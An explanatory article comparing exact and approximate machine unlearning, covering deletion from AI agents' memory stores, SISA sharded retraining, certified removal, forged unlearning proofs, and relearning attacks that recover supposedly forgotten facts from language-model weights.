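# Exact and approximate unlearning: comparing deletion from an AI agent's memory store with unlearning in model weights

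## What exact and approximate unlearning mean, for weights and for memory stores

Machine unlearning removes chosen data and their effects from a machine-learning system that has already used the data. The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang imagined systems that could forget data "and their lineages, completely and quickly" (quoted in Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Most early work was motivated by privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Complying is difficult in practice because people may withdraw consent after models have been trained on their data. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email in which UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some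 participants had withdrawn their data, by which time researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

For most of the field's history, unlearning meant removing data from a trained model. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps, also store data in written notes, which somebody can delete instantly. Whether deleting a note counts as "exact" unlearning depends on the definition of "exact", which comes from the work on models.

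### Weights, context and the memory store

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The context window is the text the model can process at once while it produces an answer, and this text does not change the weights. In retrieval, software searches an outside collection for passages relevant to the task and copies them into the context window.

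A memory store is an external collection of entries, called records, that the agent writes for itself. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a Claude model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) models how the agent and store interact as a loop. At every turn, the agent chooses an action based on the new input, its current goals and whatever a read function fetches from memory. A write function then computes the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action and the resulting feedback. In a well-designed system, the write function summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, as well as appending.

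An agent's memory influences its actions, which in turn affect what it stores next. Du worries that one erroneous entry can pollute the store for many steps through this loop. An accurate entry that its owner later regrets can spread in the same way.

Anything the system computes from a record is a derived artifact. Common kinds include summaries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search by similarity. In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on three separate days, and the agent may then consolidate the three episodes into a standing rule that this user prefers day before month. If the three episodes were deleted, the rule would remain. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) takes as a model case Generative Agents, an early simulation of a small town whose characters periodically condense their memories into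 "reflections". These go back into the store and turn up in later searches like any other record. Plans are also derived artifacts, as is cached model state, which is the intermediate results a model keeps for text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, classifies language-model memory by where it is stored. It rates memory outside the model as having the strongest support for deletion and deletion logs, and memory in weights and caches as having the weakest. These ratings are the survey's judgement, not measurements. They cover how easily an operator can find and remove an entry, but not whether removing it also removes what the agent computed from it.

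### Exact unlearning

Let A be a training algorithm and D a dataset, so that A(D) is the trained model. The forget set F is the part of D to remove, and the retain set is everything else, D ∖ F. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model, the forget set and usually the data, and returns a new model. Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition of deletion that also covers training with randomness in it. They state it for one data point at a time; for a whole forget set it becomes the requirement that, for every D and every F,

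U(A(D), F, D) has the same distribution as A(D ∖ F).

A procedure that meets this condition is exact unlearning. The right-hand side is the model that would exist if nobody had ever used F.

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that two runs with different seeds end in slightly different weights. Retraining can therefore produce many different models, so a model could be properly retrained and still fail a rule that required it to match one particular run.

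Looking at a single model can also mislead in the opposite direction, because two identical models can have different training histories. A training step moves the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) used this fact in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They took the batches that contained a point marked for deletion and looked for substitutes without it that would move the weights in almost the same way. The result is a plausible training history that never includes the point and ends, up to a small error, at the old weights. A dishonest operator could therefore claim to have unlearned the point without changing the model. The paper concludes that unlearning is a property of the procedure and that only an audit of the procedure can support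 a claim to it. That seems right, and it means nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished weights.

A model that matches the counterfactual may still get some of F right, because a model that never trained on F can generalise from the rest of the data. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore describe the target of unlearning as the *additional* knowledge that came from training on F. Their extreme example is a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". Unlike most data, this label can be reproduced only by a model that trained on the photograph, so all of the knowledge is additional and should be removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, apply this distinction to testing. A model that refuses every question about F scores zero on a test of recall, but it fails the exact standard because a properly retrained model would often score above zero.

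The standard is narrower than ordinary usage in two further ways. First, it covers only the items in F, so a fact that also occurs in an item outside F stays. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, but most of the formal literature uses "unlearning" for the narrower task, as does the definition above. Second, the standard does not require privacy. Ginart and colleagues observe that even an algorithm that prints its entire dataset could support exact deletion by printing the list again without the deleted item.

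Exact unlearning is always possible by discarding the model and training again on the retain set. Sharded schemes such as SISA reduce the retraining needed by confining each data point to one part of the model. Some methods need almost no computation to unlearn exactly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, just stores its examples and looks up the most similar ones when queried, so an example can be unlearned by deleting it from the list. Ginart and colleagues class this as "lazy" learning, because the computation waits until there is a query. A memory store that an agent only searches works in much the same way, which is why deletion from it looks exact at first. But an agent that writes weekly summaries has already done some computation on its stored entries, so a summary may retain information from an entry that is later deleted.

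### Approximate unlearning, with and without a proof

Since retraining a large model is expensive, much of the field settles for coming close. The usual measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set S of possible models,

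Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

Pr[retrained model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in S] + δ.

With ε and δ both zero the two distributions coincide, and the procedure is exact.

If ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Let S be the set of all models that give a certain user's correct street when asked. Suppose retraining produces such a model with probability 0.20, because the remaining data narrow the street down to a handful. After unlearning, the probability is then at most 1.105 × 0.20 + δ, or about 0.221 + δ. With a negligible δ, the other inequality makes it at least 0.20 / 1.105, or about 0.181. Somebody who got the correct street from the model would therefore learn very little about whether the address was ever in the training data. With ε = 3, the guarantee is very weak, because e^ε is about 20 and the same event could have any probability from about 0.01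 to about 0.96 (the upper figure comes from applying the bound to the models outside S).

Guo and colleagues describe the other parameter, δ, as a cap on the probability that the bound on the ratio does not hold. If retraining could never produce an event, multiplying its probability of zero by e^ε still gives zero, so the event can happen after unlearning with probability at most δ. For example, δ limits the probability that the unlearned model names a street that nobody could guess.

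A procedure with a proven bound of this kind is certified approximate unlearning. Proving that the new weights lie near the retrained ones is not enough, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. In a linear model, suppose each training example has its own weight, which starts at zero and moves only if that example is present. A removal method that shrinks the weight to a tiny value lands very near the retrained weights, yet anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there. Certified methods therefore hide the remaining error under noise. Guo and colleagues add a random term to the training objective and later correct the weights with one calculated step. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the certificate holds for only a limited number of them.

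Their proof covers linear models with a convex loss, which means, roughly, that the error surface is a single bowl. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, obtain certificates for convex models by taking a few gradient steps and then adding Gaussian noise, and the error does not grow as deletion requests accumulate. Deep networks are not convex, but certificates exist for them too. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe one method, in which the operator fine-tunes the model on the retain set while adding noise.

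Much of what language-model researchers have called unlearning has no certificate. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective on the forget set, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. Negative preference optimization is similar, but its updates on an example weaken as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Other methods train the model to reply that it does not know. These methods are heuristic approximate unlearning. They aim to produce the counterfactual model, or one that behaves like it, with no proven limit on how far they miss. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference, states that the ε and δ of approximate methods are generally unknown in theory. Relearning attacks exploit the remaining difference from the counterfactual to bring back forgotten content with a little further training.

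The term "approximate" is unfortunate because it covers both methods whose error has a calculated bound and methods that have merely shown no visible failure. Yoon and colleagues would call heuristic methods suppression, editing or refusal, depending on what they do, rather than unlearning. Their proposal is logical but doesn't match common usage. Zhang and colleagues keep the common name and divide approximate methods by whether they can be certified.

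### One home address in three places

Suppose a user gives an assistant agent their home address so that it can arrange deliveries. The agent saves the address in a note in its memory store. At the end of the week, a routine condenses all the notes into a summary that includes the address and the user's preference for evening deliveries. The company also logs the conversation, and a month later it fine-tunes the underlying model on logs that include it. Then the user asks the agent to forget the address.

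"Delete it" can now mean three operations. One command removes the note, and no later search of the store will return it. For the summary, someone can either cut the address out of the text or have the model write a new summary from the remaining notes, and the results may differ. If the original summary also includes the fact that vans cannot enter the street before six, cutting only the address leaves a clue to the location.

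The weights need their own unlearning procedure, exact or approximate, even after the logs are deleted. Neel and colleagues write that deleting data from a database may keep the data out of future models but leaves their influence on existing ones. They add in a footnote that future models may also be affected if they are trained starting from an existing one. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data deletion, which removes a source record such as the log; state deletion, which removes an item from a context, index, cache or memory; and parametric unlearning, which changes the weights.

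This division already affects users of commercial products. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory does not remove mentions of the same detail in past chats. To remove a detail, a user has to delete both the chat and the saved memory, then check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. For personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the relevant setting is on, and none of these deletion steps changes a model already trained on them. In an update to its consumer terms, Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future model training, but this promise does not cover models already trained on them.

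For weights, the definition of exact unlearning specifies that the model is compared with A(D ∖ F), the model retrained without the forgotten data. Neel and colleagues found that this still leaves a choice. One can require that everything the operator keeps, including private working data, look as it would after retraining, or only that the published model does. They call the stronger version "perfect" unlearning.

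For an agent, there are many more choices of what must match the counterfactual. A definition could require a match only in the agent's answers, or in the records in its store, or in its summaries, caches and weights as well. It could even cover the bytes on the disk, where a gap between two records may show that a third was once there. History independence, the property that a data structure's stored form reveals only its current contents, prevents this. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) combines it with the definition of Ginart and colleagues.

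The counterfactual is just as unsettled. It might be the present agent with one note missing, or the agent that would exist if the user had never mentioned the address. That second agent would have asked where to send the first parcel, its weekly summary would have had room for something else, and nobody would have told it to forget anything. Xu and colleagues suggest constructing such a reference by replaying the agent's history without the target event, with other inputs held fixed "where feasible". The qualification matters because those inputs include the user's later messages, some of which reply to things the agent wrote only because it had the note. So a claim that an agent has exactly forgotten the address is incomplete unless it specifies which state it covers and which counterfactual that state is compared with.

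## Retraining from scratch and sharded retraining

Discarding the old model and training a new one on the retain set meets the exact standard by construction, even if nobody understands the new model's weights. Here U ignores the old model and runs A on the retain set with fresh random seeds, so both sides of the definition's equation are the same procedure. The guarantee holds only if nothing in the new run depends on F. Starting from the old weights would break it, and so would keeping a learning rate that somebody chose by checking results on F.

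Retraining costs roughly as much as the original training, and the operator has to pay again for every request or batch of requests. The operator also needs the original training data. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay write that full retraining is often prohibitive at current model sizes, and that owners of deployed models frequently no longer have complete access to that data.

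Alkhatib and colleagues also doubt that the retrained model should be the standard, since a model that never trained on a person's data may still reveal private information about them. They would prefer a model that was trained on the data but has a statistical guarantee on what it reveals. That might be better for someone worried about leaks, but it would not satisfy someone who has withdrawn consent to any use of their data, as the UK Biobank participants did.

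### Sums that allow subtraction

Some models can match the result of retraining without being retrained. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang looked for learning algorithms that use the data only through a small number of sums.

A mean is the simplest case. Suppose the data are 4, 7 and 10, and the operator stores their sum, 21, and their count, 3, which give a mean of 7. To forget the 10, the operator subtracts 10 from the sum and 1 from the count, which leaves 11 and 2 and a mean of 5.5. The deletion is exact because someone who had only ever seen 4 and 7 would have stored the same sum and count. Deleting one number from a million would still take only two subtractions.

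More generally, let each stored sum be Gₖ = Σᵢ gₖ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is a training example and gₖ is a function fixed before training starts. The model is a function of G₁, …, Gₘ. To forget an example x, the operator replaces each Gₖ with Gₖ − gₖ(x) and recomputes the model. Naive Bayes fits this form because it classifies using counts of how often each feature occurs in each class. If 40 of 100 malicious programs contain a certain feature, the estimated probability of the feature in malicious programs is 0.40. Removing one of those 40 programs changes the estimate to 39/99, or about 0.394.

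Cao and Yang tested their unlearning method on a reimplementation of Zozzle, which detects malicious JavaScript with naive Bayes. Forgetting a sample took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. They had to change only 21 lines of code.

Neural networks do not fit this form, because the functions gₖ are not fixed in advance. Gradient descent averages the gradient over training examples at the current weights, and those weights depend on every earlier step. Removing an example from the first step changes the weights at which the second step computes its gradient, so the gradients saved from the second step onwards were computed at weights that training without the example would not have reached.

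For such algorithms, Cao and Yang subtract the example's contribution from the final state and continue training from there until the model converges again. For a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 iterations on average, compared with 42 for retraining. They call the result complete if it matches some model that retraining could have produced. This is exact unlearning when training has only one possible result, as with a support vector machine. With many possible results, the requirement is weaker than matching the whole distribution, because a run that starts near the old model may often produce models that retraining rarely would.

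### How SISA works

*Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, presents SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a scheme that still relies on retraining but reduces how much is needed.

In SISA, the operator first divides the training data at random into shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing while they train, so a record can influence only the model for its own shard. In ordinary distributed training, machines share their gradients, so a record on one machine soon influences the weights on all of them.

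The operator then divides each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, and the operator saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Training continues on the first two slices together, then on the first three, with a new checkpoint after each stage. If somebody asks to delete a record in the fourth slice, the checkpoint saved after the third slice is the last one that the record did not influence. The operator removes the record, restores that checkpoint and repeats the training from the fourth slice onwards. The record also influenced the original checkpoints saved from the fourth slice onwards, so the operator must delete them too. Replay in a running agent works the same way, with saved agent states in place of saved weights.

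For each query, every model predicts a label, and the system returns the majority label. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to weight the votes, but a deletion could then require retraining that model too, and the gain in accuracy was too modest to justify it.

To see why SISA is exact, suppose a separate random draw assigns each record to its shard. Deleting one record doesn't change the other records' assignments, which have the same distribution as if the deleted record had never existed. SISA then retrains the affected model without the record, and the other models never used it. The result therefore has the same distribution as running SISA from the start on the retain set. It need not resemble a single ordinary model trained on the same data, because the A in the definition is now SISA training.

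### What sharding saves and what it costs

Suppose an operator splits 10,000 records into 20 shards of 500. Without slices, deleting one record requires retraining that shard's model on the remaining 499 records, about a twentieth of the work of full retraining.

If 20 deletions of random records arrive together, some will fall in the same shard. Each deletion has a 0.95 chance of missing a particular shard, so the chance that all 20 miss it is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The expected number of affected shards is 20(1 − 0.95^20), or about 12.8. Retraining them involves about 6,400 records, compared with 9,980 for full retraining, so the operator saves only about a third of the work. With 60 deletions, about 19 of the 20 shards would need retraining, and sharding would save almost nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping once the number of requests in a batch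 reaches about three times the number of shards.

An operator who handles the 20 requests one at a time retrains on about 10,000 records in total. This is more than handling them as a batch requires, but full retraining after each request would involve about 200,000. Sharding therefore helps most when an operator has to respond to each request promptly.

The average speed-up from slicing cannot exceed 1.5 times, even with very many slices. The later stages of training take the most computation because they cover all the slices so far, and the operator must repeat them for nearly every deletion. With R slices, a single deletion takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard.

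In the main experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each. On Purchase, a dataset of 250,000 shopping records, they processed 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On SVHN, about 600,000 images of house numbers, they processed 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Much of the difference in speedup comes from the number of deletions, since 8 random deletions affect about 7 of the 20 shards and 18 affect about 12. In both cases accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

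Models trained on small shards are less accurate. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over five points even on simple tasks. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, where top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points. ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so each of 20 shards has about 64 photographs per class. SISA handled 39 deletions on ImageNet only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining.

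Starting from a model already trained on a related task reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images, using 10 shards, and top-5 accuracy fell by less than one point. But this method can unlearn only the CIFAR-100 images, because the ImageNet images influenced the starting weights of every shard's model.

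Operators can also save work by predicting who will ask for deletion. If they put the records of people likely to ask into a few small shards, most requests will affect only those shards. In a simulation on SVHN, this reduced retraining and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this grouping may make predictions less fair, because people from groups that a model treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data.

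### Deletion requests that depend on the model

The argument that SISA is exact assumes that deletion requests are statistically independent of the random choices in training, particularly the assignment of records to shards. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta, Jung and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when people choose what to delete after seeing what the model does.

Their example uses a model that is just a lookup table. It gives the right label for any example it trained on and a blank for everything else. The dataset contains two copies of each example, and SISA distributes them at random among three shards. If the two copies land in different shards, two of the three models give the right label, which wins the majority vote. If both land in the same shard, the other two models return blanks and outvote the correct one. The copies land in different shards with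 probability 2/3, so the ensemble gets about two thirds of the examples right.

Now suppose somebody queries the ensemble and asks to delete every example it gets right. About 200 of the 300 distinct examples are deleted, and each of the roughly 100 that remain has both of its copies in one shard. SISA retrains the affected models without the deleted records but keeps the old shard assignment, so the ensemble gets all the remaining examples wrong. Retraining from scratch would assign the records to shards again, and the new ensemble would get about 67 of the 100 right. Anyone who can query the ensemble could tell SISA's version from one retrained from scratch, even though no model in it has trained on a deleted record.

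SISA's guarantee holds for any list of deletions fixed in advance. It can fail if the list depends on the random assignment of examples to shards, because the list then makes some assignments more likely than others, while retraining would draw a new assignment independently of the list. Full retraining with fresh seeds is still exact, because it makes its random choices after the deletion request. Subtraction from stored sums is also safe when the algorithm involves no randomness.

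Gupta and colleagues also tested SISA with neural networks on three image datasets. They made the individual networks public and guessed which shard held each image by finding the network most confident of its correct label. They then chose half of the shards and deleted the images they had guessed were in them. After SISA processed the deletions, they checked whether the networks for those shards were less accurate than the others. With retraining from scratch, those networks would be less accurate half of the time. The rate under SISA differed from one half by a statistically significant amount on all three datasets.

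Their repair uses differential privacy, which usually hides the data, to hide the random choices made in training. The operator adds noise when combining the models' votes, so that the published predictions reveal little about the assignment. Each prediction still reveals a little, and once the total reaches a set limit, the operator retrains everything with a new assignment. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings. In the experiments, though, modest noise during training defeated their own attack.

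*Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even the stricter definition from Gupta and colleagues does not guarantee deletion. A requester may have learned about a record from models released before it was deleted, so the paper proposes limiting what those earlier models reveal about any record.

These objections matter because deletion requests often depend on what a system has revealed. For example, a user is more likely to ask an assistant to forget a home address after the assistant has mentioned it at an awkward moment.

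### Checking that the operator retrained

Even if the deletion requests are independent, the person who made one still has to trust the operator. Thudi and colleagues argue that exactness is a property of the procedure and cannot be determined from the final weights, which applies to SISA as much as to any other method.

Thudi and colleagues show how an operator could fake a "proof of unlearning", a training log meant to prove that a model was trained without the deleted record. The log contains every checkpoint and the batch of data used at each step, so a verifier can repeat some of the steps and check whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. The operator already has a genuine log from the original training run and only needs substitute batches for the steps that used the deleted record.

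They tried this with a small network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. For a step that had used the deleted image, they sampled many batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. Large batches make faking easier because an average over many examples varies little between batches.

Later work suggests that such fakes are harder to produce than this experiment implies. In *The Measure of Deception* (2025), Dixit, Hui and Saab study the set of possible data that would produce a given update to within a tolerance ε. They show that, under mild conditions, its volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, halving the tolerance cuts the bound by a factor of about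 1,000. They conclude that a forger would need highly unusual data, which a statistical test could detect. They also cite experiments by Suliman and colleagues in which faked batches typically produced larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training.

The disagreement is mostly about how much error to tolerate. Thudi and colleagues found their substitutes among ordinary images by accepting a small error, and a verifier must also accept some because different hardware rounds numbers differently. How often a fake would pass therefore depends on how strict the verifier can be without rejecting genuine training runs.

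Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that regulators could audit the code that implements SISA. An audit would show that the procedure is exact if the operator follows it, but the auditor would still need evidence that the operator ran that code on the right data. Cryptography might provide that evidence. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data in it. It also aims to rule out faked batches.

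### Sharding in language models

Applying SISA to all of a large language model's training would mean training many models, each on part of the data, and running all of them for every answer. The ImageNet results suggest that the loss of quality could also be severe. Researchers have therefore applied sharding mainly to fine-tuning, where most of the weights can stay fixed.

They do this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a pre-trained model. In a common type called LoRA, a layer's weight matrix W̄ stays frozen and training changes only two thin matrices, X and Y. The layer then uses W̄ + XᵀY. If W̄ has 4,096 rows and columns and X and Y have 8 rows each, the adapter has about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W̄. Setting X or Y to zero restores the original layer exactly.

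*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), by Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, introduces S³T, a system that uses this property. Some earlier systems used adapters to reduce the compute needed for SISA's retraining, but S³T can respond to a deletion without retraining immediately. It first trains the adapter in the model's top layer on slice 1. It then freezes that adapter and trains the one in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If a deletion affects slice 3 of 5, the operator switches off the third, fourth and fifth adapters. The first two can stay on because they never depended on slice 3.

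A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter, so S³T trains several copies of the model with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1. After a deletion, it uses the copy with the most adapters still active. The extra copies require more training before deployment but reduce retraining afterwards. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the system on models with 86 million to 13 billion parameters.

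They call the method exact because no active part of the model has trained on the deleted record. This differs from the definition of exact unlearning as matching A(D ∖ F). Switching off three adapters also discards what they learned from records that nobody asked to delete, whereas retraining on the retain set would produce a model with all five adapters working. The trimmed model therefore does not have the distribution of a retrained model until the operator trains the missing adapters again.

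The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody asks to delete pre-training data, which shaped the frozen weights. For the user whose home address was in a company's fine-tuning logs, S³T could remove the influence of those logs, provided the address was not also in the pre-training data. For pre-training data, full retraining is still the usual route to exact unlearning. In their 2026 review of 187 works, Zhang and colleagues write that exact unlearning typically requires retraining from scratch, which often makes it impractical.

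## Relearning attacks on gradient-based unlearning

Most unlearning methods for large language models avoid retraining by taking a limited number of gradient steps from the existing weights, using a new loss designed to make the model worse on the forget set. The model then scores much lower on questions about the forgotten data. But a little further training often raises the score again, even when the new training data does not contain the answers.

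### Four losses that lower a score

Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, minimises

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(x).

The gradient ascent loss has no lower limit. Reducing a sentence's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves the loss as much as reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.000001, so the updates continue long after the model has stopped producing the sentence, and they damage the model's other knowledge. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and accuracy fell to zero on both the forget set and the retain set.

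Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit this damage. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the loss as

Loss_GD = −Loss_Forget + α · Loss_Retain,

where α sets how much the retain set counts. With α = 0, it is gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage in another way. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give the loss as

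L_NPO = −(2/β) · average over the forget set of log σ(−β log r),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Differentiating this shows that each update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the factor is 1. With β = 1, once the text has become a hundred times less likely, the factor is about 0.02. The updates therefore almost stop when the model is unlikely to produce the text, even if the weights still contain the information.

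Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at an intermediate layer. If h(t) is the hidden state for token t, the forget loss is

L_RMU = average over the forget set of Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where u is a random direction and c is a constant. A second term keeps the hidden states for retained text close to their original values. On forgotten topics, the later layers receive something close to noise. But RMU changes only a few chosen layers, and information in the others can survive.

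All four losses depend on the model's outputs or activations, and very different weights can give the same low loss. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), updating only the final classifying part of an image classifier reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0%, the same as retraining from scratch. Accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 images stayed at about 93%, so neither accuracy score would have shown that most of the network had not changed.

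### A missing book title comes back

Early relearning tests often trained on text that contained the answers, so researchers could not tell relearning from ordinary learning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* to separate the two.

One experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on TOFU before they unlearn part of it. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. Hu and colleagues used 200 question-answer pairs about 10 authors as the forget set and applied gradient ascent to Phi-1.5, a small language model. For each author, they chose one book title and set aside every pair that mentioned it. They then trained the unlearned model on some of the remaining pairs and tested whether it could produce the missing title.

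In one example, the original model completed a list of an author's books with "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, it produced "Tensor Law" instead. After further training on pairs that named only a different book by the same author, its output was "Le Petit Sultan" again. That title could not be inferred from the new training data, so it must have survived in the weights.

The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was shallow, meaning that the model had changed little from the original. Deeper unlearning made the titles harder to recover. The success rate fell when relearning continued beyond 40 steps.

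According to Hu and colleagues, the recovery happens because gradient ascent and NPO make each token less likely given the tokens before it, but do not remove the associations between tokens. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on lists of common names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". Seventeen steps of this training brought the pair back in every test when it had occurred seven times in the original lists, but it never came back when it had occurred only once. Details that usually appear together, such as a user's street and postcode, probably return easily too.

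Another relearning test used a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and public background articles that did not contain the answers. The unlearned model's average answer quality rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale. This result is harder to interpret than the one for book titles, because a language model might infer some answers from the background material.

### Has the information gone, or is it hidden?

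Deeb and Roger give a formal test of removal. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The procedure has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had trained on that date instead. If unlearning has removed the date, the final weights have the same distribution in both cases, so no examination of them could reveal which year was correct. The test applies only to answers that nobody can guess from general knowledge.

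Exact unlearning passes this test when the answer occurs only in the forget set, because the retraining data then doesn't contain it. Inexact procedures can also pass. For example, setting every weight to zero would remove the date along with everything else.

Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate how much information remains in the weights after unlearning. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They unlearn both sets, train the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. Since T reveals nothing about V, any knowledge of V must come from the unlearned weights.

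Their main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts came from three datasets: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, and adjusted the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. After training on T, the unlearned models' accuracy on V was at least 88% of the original model's after the same training.

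If the original model scored 70%, for example, the unlearned one scored at least 61.6%. The questions had four options, so even if unlearning had removed the information completely, a model that only guessed would score about 25%, or 36% of the original's score.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the dataset of years until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, but training on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

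Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then unlearned them. The recovery ratio was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Their accuracy on V was therefore also below 35%, while a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after training on T. Gradient difference may really have removed most of this knowledge. If that holds more widely, a home address from a company's fine-tuning logs would be easier to remove than one from the pre-training data. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which rely on fine-tuned facts, may then make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

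A relearning attack can show that information remained, but it cannot prove that the information is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not expose V. Deeb and Roger tested one difficult case. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half, so the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. The attack raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays from 35% to 83%.

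### The same training on a retrained model

Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much knowledge returned. Testing whether the unlearning was exact requires comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. If unlearning is exact, the two models have the same distribution, and giving both the same further training cannot make their distributions differ. So if the unlearned model regularly recovers the forgotten data and the retrained model does not, the unlearning was not exact.

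In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using image classifiers small enough to retrain. They argue that the comparison is difficult with language models because nobody can identify every training example that contributed to a piece of knowledge, and because a model can infer facts it never saw.

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and a model retrained without them classified only about half of them correctly. Forgetting ordinary aeroplanes would not show whether unlearning had worked, because a retrained model classifies those correctly anyway.

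Several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 50%, which seemed to match retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the models further on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at about 50%. The retrained model had the same further training, so the difference must come from what the unlearned models had kept.

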